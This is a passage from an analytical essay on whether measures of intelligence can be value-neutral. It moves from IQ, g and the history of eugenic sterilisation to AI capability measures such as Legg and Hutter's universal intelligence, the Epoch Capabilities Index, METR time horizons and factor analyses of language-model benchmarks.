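Another reply is to stop using the word "intelligence". Jensen came to think that psychologists would never agree on what it means, and that they should study g instead when they compare people. Warne and Burningham made a similar proposal for cross-cultural research. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li report that Warne and Burningham wanted a subject whose boundaries were a matter of "statistical observation". The philosopher Anna Alexandrova and her colleague Mark Fabian describe this as a common strategy in the social sciences. Well-being researchers, for example, may replace the everyday idea with a technical one that they can define as they please.

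The proposal is better than its critics allow. A researcher can look for a general factor without deciding whether it is good to have a lot of it, so step 6 of Anderson's argument doesn't apply to her question. Her own tastes won't affect the result much either, since different broad batteries yield nearly the same g. The definition of g is therefore closer to neutral than that of "intelligence", though someone still has to decide which tasks are mental tests. The new name doesn't make measurement neutral across groups, because researchers still have to check that equal scores mean equal ability.

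People also tend to translate g back into the everyday word "intelligence". Schools and employers are interested in g because they think it has something to do with being clever. People soon used "IQ" in ordinary praise and abuse as well. Donald Trump, for instance, called Joe Biden "another low IQ individual". If a psychologist reports that two groups differ in g, newspapers will say that they differ in intelligence, and readers will draw conclusions about which group is better. She may fairly say that she never claimed this. But if the finding matters to people only when they translate it back into the everyday word, she has merely postponed the value judgement.

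Some people would abandon the concept of intelligence altogether. In 2018 the disability advocate Amy Sequenzia called it "ableist", meaning prejudiced against disabled people. There is also a practical case for doing without it in schools. For the two girls in the Chicago court case, their particular learning difficulties mattered, not their overall scores. A teacher who knows about such a difficulty can do something about it, but she can do very little with an IQ score of 70.

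A school can stop using the word "intelligence" and still rank its pupils by a general score. Schools in the United Kingdom once used IQ tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. IQ tests fell out of favour for this, but British schools still use "cognitive ability tests", whose results correlate highly with g. Any good or harm that comes from ranking children by a general score will come from these tests too. An overall score is sometimes useful, for example as a sign that a quiet pupil with poor marks could do much harder work.

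### Curry's relativism

We could try to say what people mean by the everyday concept instead of replacing it. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) defends the definition behind his view of g, that intelligent people are better than others at solving intellectual problems that whoever calls them intelligent considers worth solving. He accepts that this makes intelligence relative to the person judging.

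Curry's evidence is that people's ideas of intelligence follow their ideas of success. In one American study, white and Asian parents who stressed achievement at school thought of intelligence mainly as analytical ability, while Latino parents who stressed getting on with other people thought of it more as social competence. The Chewa people of Zambia include obedience and cooperation in their idea of intelligence. In the Kenyan village where Sternberg tested children's knowledge of herbal medicine, many families place little value on Western schooling, and some people refuse to take bookish children as apprentices because they think such children have the wrong priorities.

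Curry imagines a child from this village whose uncle considers her smart, while an American teacher considers her unintelligent. Curry thinks neither of them is wrong. In his view, there is no single fact about whether she is intelligent, only the facts that she is intelligent by her uncle's standards and not by the teacher's.

Whether the girl can choose the right plant and the right dose doesn't depend on her uncle's opinion, and he could be mistaken about it. Curry borrows the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that behaviour can contain real patterns that we notice only when we interpret people in a certain way. The girl's skill is a real pattern, but it counts as intelligence only relative to somebody's idea of what an intelligent person is like. Curry therefore disagrees with Sternberg's remark that intelligence "really is nothing in particular". He also rejects Sternberg's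 view that we should judge people's intelligence by their own standards of success, because the uncle and the teacher can each apply their own standards to the girl.

Most defenders of g think there is one intelligence and Gardner thinks there are several, but they agree that what counts as intelligence is the same for everyone. Curry objects that if either theory were an account of the everyday concept, the villagers would be systematically wrong when they say that children who left school early are smart. Yet these judgements help the villagers predict who will do well in the village.

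A defender of g could answer that the villagers are right about something, but that it isn't intelligence. This is more plausible for obedience than for knowing which plant cures a stomach ache. Knowing the cure is an intellectual achievement by almost any standard, but obedience isn't, and it is hard to see how it makes anyone better at solving intellectual problems. So either the Chewa word means something broader than "intelligence", or Curry is wrong that solving problems is the common core of the concept.

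Curry's account is about the everyday concept of intelligence, so it cannot show that psychologists are wrong to define a technical one. But if he is right, no definition of a measure of intelligence in the everyday sense can be neutral, because somebody has to decide whose problems count. Once they have, testing how well people solve those problems can be neutral. His account also raises a problem for comparisons between cultures that the statistical checks don't address. A vocabulary test could measure the same ability equally well in California and in the Kenyan village, yet be a test of intelligence by the standards of only one of those places.

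### Saying what the score is for

If intelligence is relative to the problems that someone thinks worth solving, test makers could say which problems they mean. A publisher might claim only that its test identifies six-year-olds likely to fall behind in reading within two years. The facts would then determine which tasks to include, how to weight them, and which later outcome to check the scores against. People who disagree about whether schools should separate weak readers from strong ones could still agree about how accurate the test is. Binet's original purpose was nearly this specific.

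The definition of a score with a stated purpose is not neutral, because somebody chose the purpose, but anyone can see that choice and object to it. The test can still be carried out neutrally. The publisher would have to check whether the score is neutral across groups. The stated purpose makes clear which outcome to use for that check, though people may still disagree about what counts as a fair prediction.

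Stating a purpose for each test would be less convenient, because a school, a clinic and an employer can all use one IQ test but might need three tests with separate purposes. "Success in life" would not work as a shared purpose, because people disagree about what success is. Stating a purpose also does not make it a good one; Terman, for example, was open about whom he wanted to stop from having children.

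### Sterilisation, exclusion and hierarchy

Cave argues that people have long used claims about mental ability to justify power. Aristotle held that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. European colonisers later argued that the peoples they conquered were not intelligent enough to govern themselves. Nineteenth-century scientists tried and failed to support such rankings by measuring skulls. Galton, who invented the word "eugenics" for improving human stock by selective breeding, believed that poor people were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and that society should discourage them from having children.

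Intelligence tests seemed to give these beliefs scientific support. During the First World War, a group of American psychologists that included Carl Brigham of Princeton tested 1.75 million army recruits. In 1923 Brigham used the results to rank races, with what he called the Nordic race at the top and black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless. By then, according to Cave, his work had helped maintain racial segregation and bring in much stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe as the Nazis gained strength. Its effect on the immigration laws is disputed. The psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein found in 1983 that Congress had almost ignored the tests when it passed the 1924 law.

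Test scores played a more direct part in sterilisation. In 1924 Virginia chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in one of its institutions, to test a new law that allowed it to sterilise people it considered feeble-minded. She had scored a mental age of nine on the Stanford-Binet, below Terman's cutoff of 11 for adults. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927, and the state sterilised her. Officials had also judged her baby daughter below normal, but the daughter later made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised about 60,000 people under such laws, though test scores were only one of the grounds.

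Cave says this history does not discredit psychometrics as a whole, and he takes no position on whether the science of general intelligence is sound. This is the right starting point, because eugenicists also relied on family trees and school records, and an accurate measurement remains accurate even if someone uses it for a wicked purpose.

Some of the record does bear on accuracy, though, because the people who used the scores were often wrong about what they meant. Gould pointed out that in Brigham's own data, immigrants who had lived in America longer scored higher. Brigham concluded that the more recent arrivals came from worse stock, when the obvious explanation was that people did better as they got used to the language and the country. Virginia treated Carrie Buck's score as evidence of a permanent, inherited defect. Binet had declined to draw either conclusion from his test. These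 were mistakes about construct validity, whether or not anyone acted on them.

The psychologists' motives are weaker evidence. Cave says Terman believed the tests would show that the established order, with educated white men at the top, was right. People are less likely to look for faults in a test that produces the result they expect, which is a good reason to check Terman's work carefully. But his expectations don't show whether the work was faulty, and he did accept the girls' small lead in his 1916 data. Modern tests also have different questions and better norms, so the faults of the army tests are not evidence that the WAIS-5 has the same ones.

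The history of forced sterilisation is better evidence that the word "intelligence" carries a value judgement than that the measurements do. A poor memory for digits would hardly have seemed a reason to sterilise anyone. Officials could sterilise people with low total test scores because they took those scores to show that a person was "feeble-minded", and many people at the time thought feeble-minded people were worth less than others.

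## How the choice of tasks decides an AI system's score

A test for machines does not have to resemble a school examination, because a machine need not have eyes, speak a human language or live among people. In theory, computer scientists could define machine intelligence without relying on anyone's idea of which abilities are worth having. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), probably the most ambitious attempt to do this, proposed counting every task a computer could set instead of selecting some.

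### A score for every possible task

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. Chess, with a reward for winning, is also an environment in this sense, and so is almost any other task.

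Their measure of an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length, in bits (ones and zeros), of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Σ means we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, halving it for each extra bit in the environment's program. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

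Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. For example, the expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and gives 58 for the fifth. Someone who used it to answer 58 would be marked wrong, even though the formula fits all the numbers given.

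By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very little intelligence because it can only play chess. A crude program that only remembers which actions led to rewards would score higher.

Legg and Hutter say that their approach doesn't define intelligence in terms of any particular culture or species. But somebody still has to decide what counts as doing well, even though nobody picks the tasks. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on each, and then earns 1.0 on every later turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 points to 36, but the explorer overtakes it after 640 turns. Which agent is better depends on how much we value quick results. Legg and Hutter avoid making this choice by leaving it to the rewards in each environment, so some environments favour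 speed and others favour patience. The overall balance then depends on how much weight each environment gets.

The weights are also open to objection. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights. Preferring simple explanations may be a good way to find the truth, but it doesn't follow that performance in simple environments matters most. A hospital takes far longer to describe than a coin game, so success in a hospital would add almost nothing to the score.

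The formula is also unusable as it stands, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) admit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Anyone who builds one has to test agents on a sample of environments and decide how to draw the sample.

### The same tasks in another programming language

The length of a program depends on the programming language, much as the length of a sentence depends on whether it is in English or German. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a "reference machine", an idealised computer that fixes the language. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only three environments, which reward translating, summarising and programming. Systems A and B earn these rewards:

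| | Translating | Summarising | Programming | Score with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ | Score with weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.65 |

On one reference machine, the translating environment might have a one-bit program and the other two environments two-bit programs. The weights are then ½, ¼ and ¼, and A scores higher. On another machine, the programming environment might have the one-bit program, and B scores higher, although neither system has changed. B scores higher whenever programming has more than 40 per cent of the weight. As with Ana and Ben, the order would stay the same under every weighting only if one system were better at everything.

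Under a standard theorem, changing the machine changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Even a 20-bit difference, which hardly matters to the length of a million-bit program, can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accepted that a different machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

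Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. Suppose an environment gives the maximum reward for ever if the agent's first action is to press the left button, and nothing if the agent presses the right one. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent that presses left first scores above 0.999 and every agent that presses right first scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. Using similar constructions, Leike and Hutter proved that any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, scores as close as we like to the maximum on some machine. An agent that is perfect on one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

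They also called the machines in their proofs unnatural, so a defender of the measure could insist on a natural one. But nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify them by how easily machines can imitate one another, but his method gave no answer. Another idea is to allow only machines that a short program can translate into some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

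This doesn't mean that every choice is equally good. With most sensible choices of reference machine, a program that can learn many things would presumably still score higher than Deep Blue. The choice is more likely to matter between two capable systems with different strengths, which are the comparisons people argue about.

### Why equal weights do not help

Treating all tasks equally, even when there are finitely many, can give every system the same score. Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and a system has to predict its state on Wednesday from its states on Monday and Tuesday. If each of the eight possible patterns for the three days counts as one task, a system that always predicts "the same as Tuesday" is right in four of them, and so is one that always predicts "the opposite of Tuesday". Any other system is also right in four, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday,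 two patterns remain possible, and the lamp is on on Wednesday in one and off in the other.

This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that if we count every logically possible task equally, a system that learns from experience does no better on average than one that ignores it. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples in 1996. In 1997, he and William Macready proved one for methods of searching for the best solution.

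Learning has an advantage only if some patterns count for more than others. For instance, if each of the two patterns in which the lamp never changes counts three times as much as each of the other six, "the same as Tuesday" is right two-thirds of the time and "the opposite of Tuesday" only one-third.

The theorem is compatible with some AI systems being better than others in practice. Lamps, weather and people behave with some regularity, so a system that exploits this will do better in our world than one that doesn't. But every ranking rests on assumptions about which tasks to expect or which ones matter. Legg and Hutter's ranking rests on the assumption that simple environments deserve more weight.

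### Making the assumptions explicit

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built such assumptions into his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He held that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that a test of general AI should use humans as its standard of comparison. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within that range of tasks. His measure has to account for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how different the new tasks are from those it has already encountered.

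Suppose two programs play a new board game equally well, but one needed a million practice games and the other needed a hundred. A test of skill would give them the same score. Chollet would call the second program more intelligent, provided that its programmers hadn't built in more knowledge of the game. If a test doesn't account for practice and built-in knowledge, a developer can raise a program's score by collecting more practice material or by writing special rules for the tasks on the test.

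Somebody still has to decide which priors count, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out. Chollet chose four that he thought all people share: a basic grasp of objects, of agents with goals, of counting and of simple geometry. The 2022 paper accepts this restriction as reasonable but notes that it is hard to weigh built-in structure against experience. People may be born with brains ready to learn language, while a language model learns from far more words than any child hears, and it is not obvious how much text should count as equal to an inherited brain.

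People also disagree about whether intelligence means efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces entirely to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already argued against including efficient use of resources in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we would not call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Their argument is about computing power rather than the amount of practice a learner needs, and their own measure does reward agents that learn quickly from what they see.

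Chollet's definition isn't neutral, and he doesn't claim it is. Its advantage is that he states his priors, so a critic who thinks he chose the wrong ones knows exactly what to object to.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Organisations that rank AI systems have to use the benchmarks that exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it compares to an IQ test. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the index is meant to solve the problem that each benchmark is useful for only a short time. Models improve quickly, and a benchmark can't rank models that all score 0 or all score 100 per cent, just as an IQ question can't rank people who all fail it or all pass it.

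Their method gives each model a single number for capability (C), and each benchmark one number for difficulty (D) and another for slope (a). The slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it should score 88 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. They could then compare two models that had never been tested on the same benchmark, because other models had been tested on the benchmarks used for each.

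Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. These values are conventions, like the IQ scale's mean of 100.

Epoch's statistical model sets the weights, giving more influence to benchmarks that are more informative about capability. But people still have to choose the benchmarks, and Epoch looks for ones that are diverse, widely used, not yet too easy and "economically valuable". Economic value is a good reason to choose a task, but it is also a judgement about which abilities are worth having, much like Binet's view that judgement matters most in practical life.

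The choice of benchmarks matters because adding one changes the weights. If A and B took one test each of translating, summarising and programming, and all the tests counted equally, A would win by 0.63 to 0.53. If someone added a second programming test with the same results, B would win by 0.65 to 0.50. A statistical model like Epoch's would not simply average the scores, but the second test would still give it more information about programming relative to the other tasks.

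Epoch acknowledges some of these limits. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for fields such as mathematics, so a model with a general value of 155 might have a mathematics value of 160. A model's value may shift when new results for other models come in, even if its own results stay the same. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Some results come from developers, who may report only their best, so Epoch also runs its own tests and uses independent ones.

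Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also publishes an index, which it revises from time to time. If a new version contains harder benchmarks, a model's score can fall even though the model hasn't changed, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list of tasks from psychology instead. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. From the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model they derived ten abilities, and they made each worth 10 points out of 100:

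| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues say they used equal weights to give priority to breadth. This is a sensible choice for a measure of general intelligence, but the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model doesn't require it, since some of the model's broad abilities are much closer to g than others. With equal weights, auditory processing, which includes keeping a musical beat, counts as much as reasoning about new problems.

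Other weights would give different totals. If storing long-term memories counted for 30 per cent and the other nine abilities were weighted equally, GPT-5 would score 44. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven were weighted equally, it would score 74. Someone could describe the same model as less than halfway to AGI or as about three-quarters of the way there.

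Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weighting a system could get 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything it learns. He doubts that we should call such a system generally intelligent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes a similar objection to the use of an ordinary average, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. He suggests a family of averages:

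average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p reduce the average more when scores are uneven. For example, a system with scores of 50 and 50 averages 50 whatever p is. A system with scores of 90 and 10 also averages 50 when p is 1, but its average approaches 30 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and is 18 when p is −1 (the harmonic mean).

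Fourati takes the mean of these averages for all values of p from −1 to 1. His method reduced GPT-5's total from 58 to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. The totals fell only because he combined the same individual scores differently.

His results also depend on how he handles GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores are, so he replaces it with one-millionth of a full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Using one-hundredth instead would have given about 39 per cent, and no test could show which replacement is right.

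Fourati supports his measure by noting that the 24 per cent it gives GPT-5 is closer than the ordinary average of 58 per cent to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles that follows Chollet's ideas. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent there. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things, and the ordinary average would look better beside an easier benchmark. His more basic point is good, because some failures do ruin everything else. An assistant that has to learn a client's habits over several months is useless if it can't form memories. The same failure hardly matters to someone who wants a letter translated, so the right rule for combining the scores depends on the job.

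Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude physical skills from their list of abilities, much as Jensen did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that their definition leaves out acting on one's own initiative and doesn't make clear whether solving a task on request is enough. The list includes planning, but as one of five parts of reasoning. A system might therefore pass every item when asked and still be unable to run a project for a month without help.

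Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a set of well-specified tasks, not a fixed collection of questions. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers. But two honest assessors might use different tests and reach different totals, so applying the definition is less neutral than scoring a benchmark with an answer key.

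### Questions that leading models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which has 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of subjects and a fixed answer key. The paper reports that leading models already scored over 90 per cent on older benchmarks, which were no longer useful for distinguishing between them. To make sure the new questions were hard enough, the organisers tried each one on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly.

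Terman also removed questions that didn't help him rank people, but rejecting questions because particular test takers can answer them has an odder effect, as it can give equally good test takers different scores. Suppose that models X and Y each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 700 that both get right. If the organisers reject every question that X gets right, 200 remain. X scores 0 per cent on these and Y scores 50 per cent, although both scored 80 per cent on the original 1,000.

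Leading models therefore scored low when the exam came out partly because of how the organisers had chosen the questions. Their scores did not show how far they were from human experts in general. Nobody selected the questions by testing them on later models, so those models' progress on the exam is evidence that they can answer questions which earlier models could not.

The mix of subjects also affects the score. According to *ReThinker* (2026), mathematics accounts for 45 per cent of the 2,158 text-only questions, and biology and medicine for 10 per cent. On these questions, a model that improved by 10 percentage points in mathematics alone would gain 4.5 points overall, but the same improvement in biology and medicine would add only 1 point. The organisers say they emphasised mathematics because it tests deep reasoning that is useful in many fields. They also wanted answers that a computer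 could mark, which rules out questions on which experts might reasonably disagree.

### What the defenders can say

People who build broad indices can reply that the exact mix of benchmarks matters less than these examples suggest, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For each benchmark, Epoch publishes a curve showing the expected score at any given ECI value. Someone who knows a model's ECI value can therefore predict its score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, and then check the prediction. Such predictions would be unlikely to work well if the list of benchmarks reflected only Epoch's tastes.

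This is a good defence of the index as a summary, and Ho and colleagues don't claim much more. They call the assumption that a single number can represent a model's capability "over-simplified", and point out that few benchmarks are designed to capture how complicated real work is. They also find it reassuring that the ranking matches their experience of using the models. That is some evidence, though it resembles the agreement between early IQ tests and teachers' opinions. If nearly all benchmarks consist of short questions with clear answers, an index can predict a model's score on every one of them and still be a poor guide to how well it would work as a manager or a nurse.

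Another defence is to state what a test is for, as makers of IQ tests could do. Researchers at Stanford University took this approach in 2022 with HELM, a set of tests for language models. They listed the uses and qualities that a full evaluation should cover, tested as many as they could, and named some of the gaps, such as answering questions in neglected dialects of English. They measured accuracy, fairness, efficiency and how often models produced abusive text, so a hospital and a games company can use the same results but prioritise different measures.

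METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds out which of these the model can do. It then fits an S-shaped curve like Epoch's to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, and a is again a slope. METR calls h the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon is measured in minutes, which people understand outside the test, whereas an ECI of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The horizon is also clearly about certain kinds of task, so someone who wants to know whether a model can comfort a patient can see that METR hasn't measured that.

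People still chose to test software tasks and to set the success rate at 50 per cent. A company that needs its software to work four times out of five would want the 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. Neither choice is a mistake, as long as people don't treat the result as a measure of general intelligence.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

An index can rank models correctly but misrepresent how far apart they are. Epoch says a gain from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics object that no benchmark result could establish this.

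We could replace the models' capability numbers with any others that keep the models in the same order, redraw each benchmark's curve to match, and still predict exactly the same scores. Epoch's method rules this out only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which can be shifted or stretched but not bent. Real benchmarks fit that shape only roughly.

A curve with a different shape would give different distances between models. Suppose three models score 50, 73 and 88 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On Epoch's curve, each model is one unit above the one before. Statisticians also use an S-shaped curve that rises slowly from zero and levels off abruptly near 100 per cent. On that curve, the gap between 50 and 73 per cent is about a third larger than the gap between 73 and 88. Terman and Merrill had the same difficulty with IQ scores, because they could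 get equal units only by assuming a bell curve.

METR's measure has a natural unit, but the minutes measure the task, not the model's ability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If equal numbers of minutes are equal amounts of capability, the step between the two versions was larger than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. If we count doublings instead, the step was about 1.3 doublings, while going from one minute to 293 takes more than eight. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. The same progress can therefore look steady on Epoch's index but rapidly accelerating in METR's minutes.

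The benchmarks also change along with the models. Epoch's index and METR's horizon both began to rise faster in 2024, around the time developers introduced models trained to reason step by step. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning appeared in the same period. These tests suited the new models and separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did, so part of the apparent acceleration may have come from the change in tests. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and the models may well have improved faster too.

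This objection matters little for claims that one model is better than another, because the order stays the same, but it matters much more for claims about whether progress is speeding up. Epoch takes a steeper trend in its index as a sign of faster progress, and Ho and colleagues hope to use such a change as an early warning that AI systems have begun to improve themselves. In simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But the simulations used artificial data, which can't show whether equal steps on the real scale are equal amounts of progress.

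*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking particular milestones instead of combining them into a single number, and comparing examples of different models' work side by side. It also recommends looking at how much people use AI systems and what they are willing to pay for them, though these figures come later and are harder to collect. A milestone such as "can do a small firm's accounts for a year without a serious error" avoids the problem of equal steps, because a model either reaches it or doesn't. Someone still has to choose the milestones and decide how bad an accounting error must be to count as serious.

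## Whether AI systems share a general factor

Epoch's index gives each model a single number, which makes sense only if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test.

### One factor or several

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed how 29 language models performed on 27 tasks from HELM. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors described the results best, accounting for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variation. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension, predicting the next word, and reasoning, and concluded that language models have more than one ability. But the factors correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could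 still be a general factor above them, as in the hierarchy that Thurstone came to accept. The three-factor model also fitted the data rather poorly, as the researchers had expected with so few models.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. On 12 tests they found a general factor and, below it, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac put the usual figure for people at 40 to 50 per cent.

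Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed two versions of Hugging Face's public ranking, each with six benchmarks. He also found a general factor in both, but that factor alone did not fit the scores well. In the older version, one benchmark tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and another tests whether it avoids popular misconceptions. After he allowed for the general factor, scores on these two correlated at −0.56. So among models of the same general level, those better at continuing everyday scenes tended to be worse at avoiding misconceptions.

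Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for components in the data behind Epoch's index. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight and accounts for about half the variation. The second is barely distinguishable from chance. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

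Two papers report even stronger general factors than Epoch did. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor in results published by Artificial Analysis. Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but most models had taken only some of them, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks.

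| | Models | Benchmarks | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors (before rounding each) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
| Federiakin, older ranking | 3,792 | 6 | 77% by the general factor (calculated from its loadings) |
| Federiakin, newer ranking | 1,543 | 6 | 59% by the general factor (calculated from its loadings) |
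| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% by the first component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by the general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the gap between Epoch's 50 per cent and Krakauer's 90. Krakauer's five benchmarks all consist of written questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Epoch's list also includes tests in which models interpret videos, operate a computer and play a factory-building game. A general factor will seem stronger if the tests are all similar, which is also true of the test batteries that psychologists give to people.

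### Test takers from the same few companies

A sample of 591 AI models is weaker evidence for a general factor than a sample of 591 unrelated people, even after researchers remove the obvious duplicates. A few companies make most of the well-known models. OpenAI made nine of the 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' sample, and Cohere made eight. Many of the models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few originals. Nobody designs people to do well on intelligence tests, but Krakauer points out that AI developers train their models on much the same internet text, know which benchmarks other people will use, and try to raise their scores on them.

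Models also improve quickly, so a sample that covers several years mixes weak old models with strong new ones. This can produce a high correlation between unrelated abilities. Suppose a researcher tests equal numbers of models from two generations on two benchmarks. The older models average 30 on both benchmarks and the newer ones average 80. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 10, and a model's two scores are independent.

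The average for all the models is 55, so each generation's average is 25 points away from it. The variance of each benchmark, over all the models, is the variance within generations plus the variance between them:

variance = 10² + 25² = 725

The average product of a model's two scores, measured from 55, comes only from the difference between generations, because the differences within a generation are unrelated and cancel out:

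average product = 25 × 25 = 625

The correlation is therefore 625 ÷ 725, or 0.86. With five benchmarks like this, the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.86) ÷ 5, or 89 per cent of the variation, almost exactly what Krakauer found. But someone choosing between two new models could not use their translation scores to predict which was better at mathematics.

Similarly, if psychologists tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size, because older children have larger vocabularies and bigger feet. Wechsler's method avoids this by comparing people only with others of the same age, but most rankings of AI models don't make a similar adjustment.

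### Removing the effect of release dates

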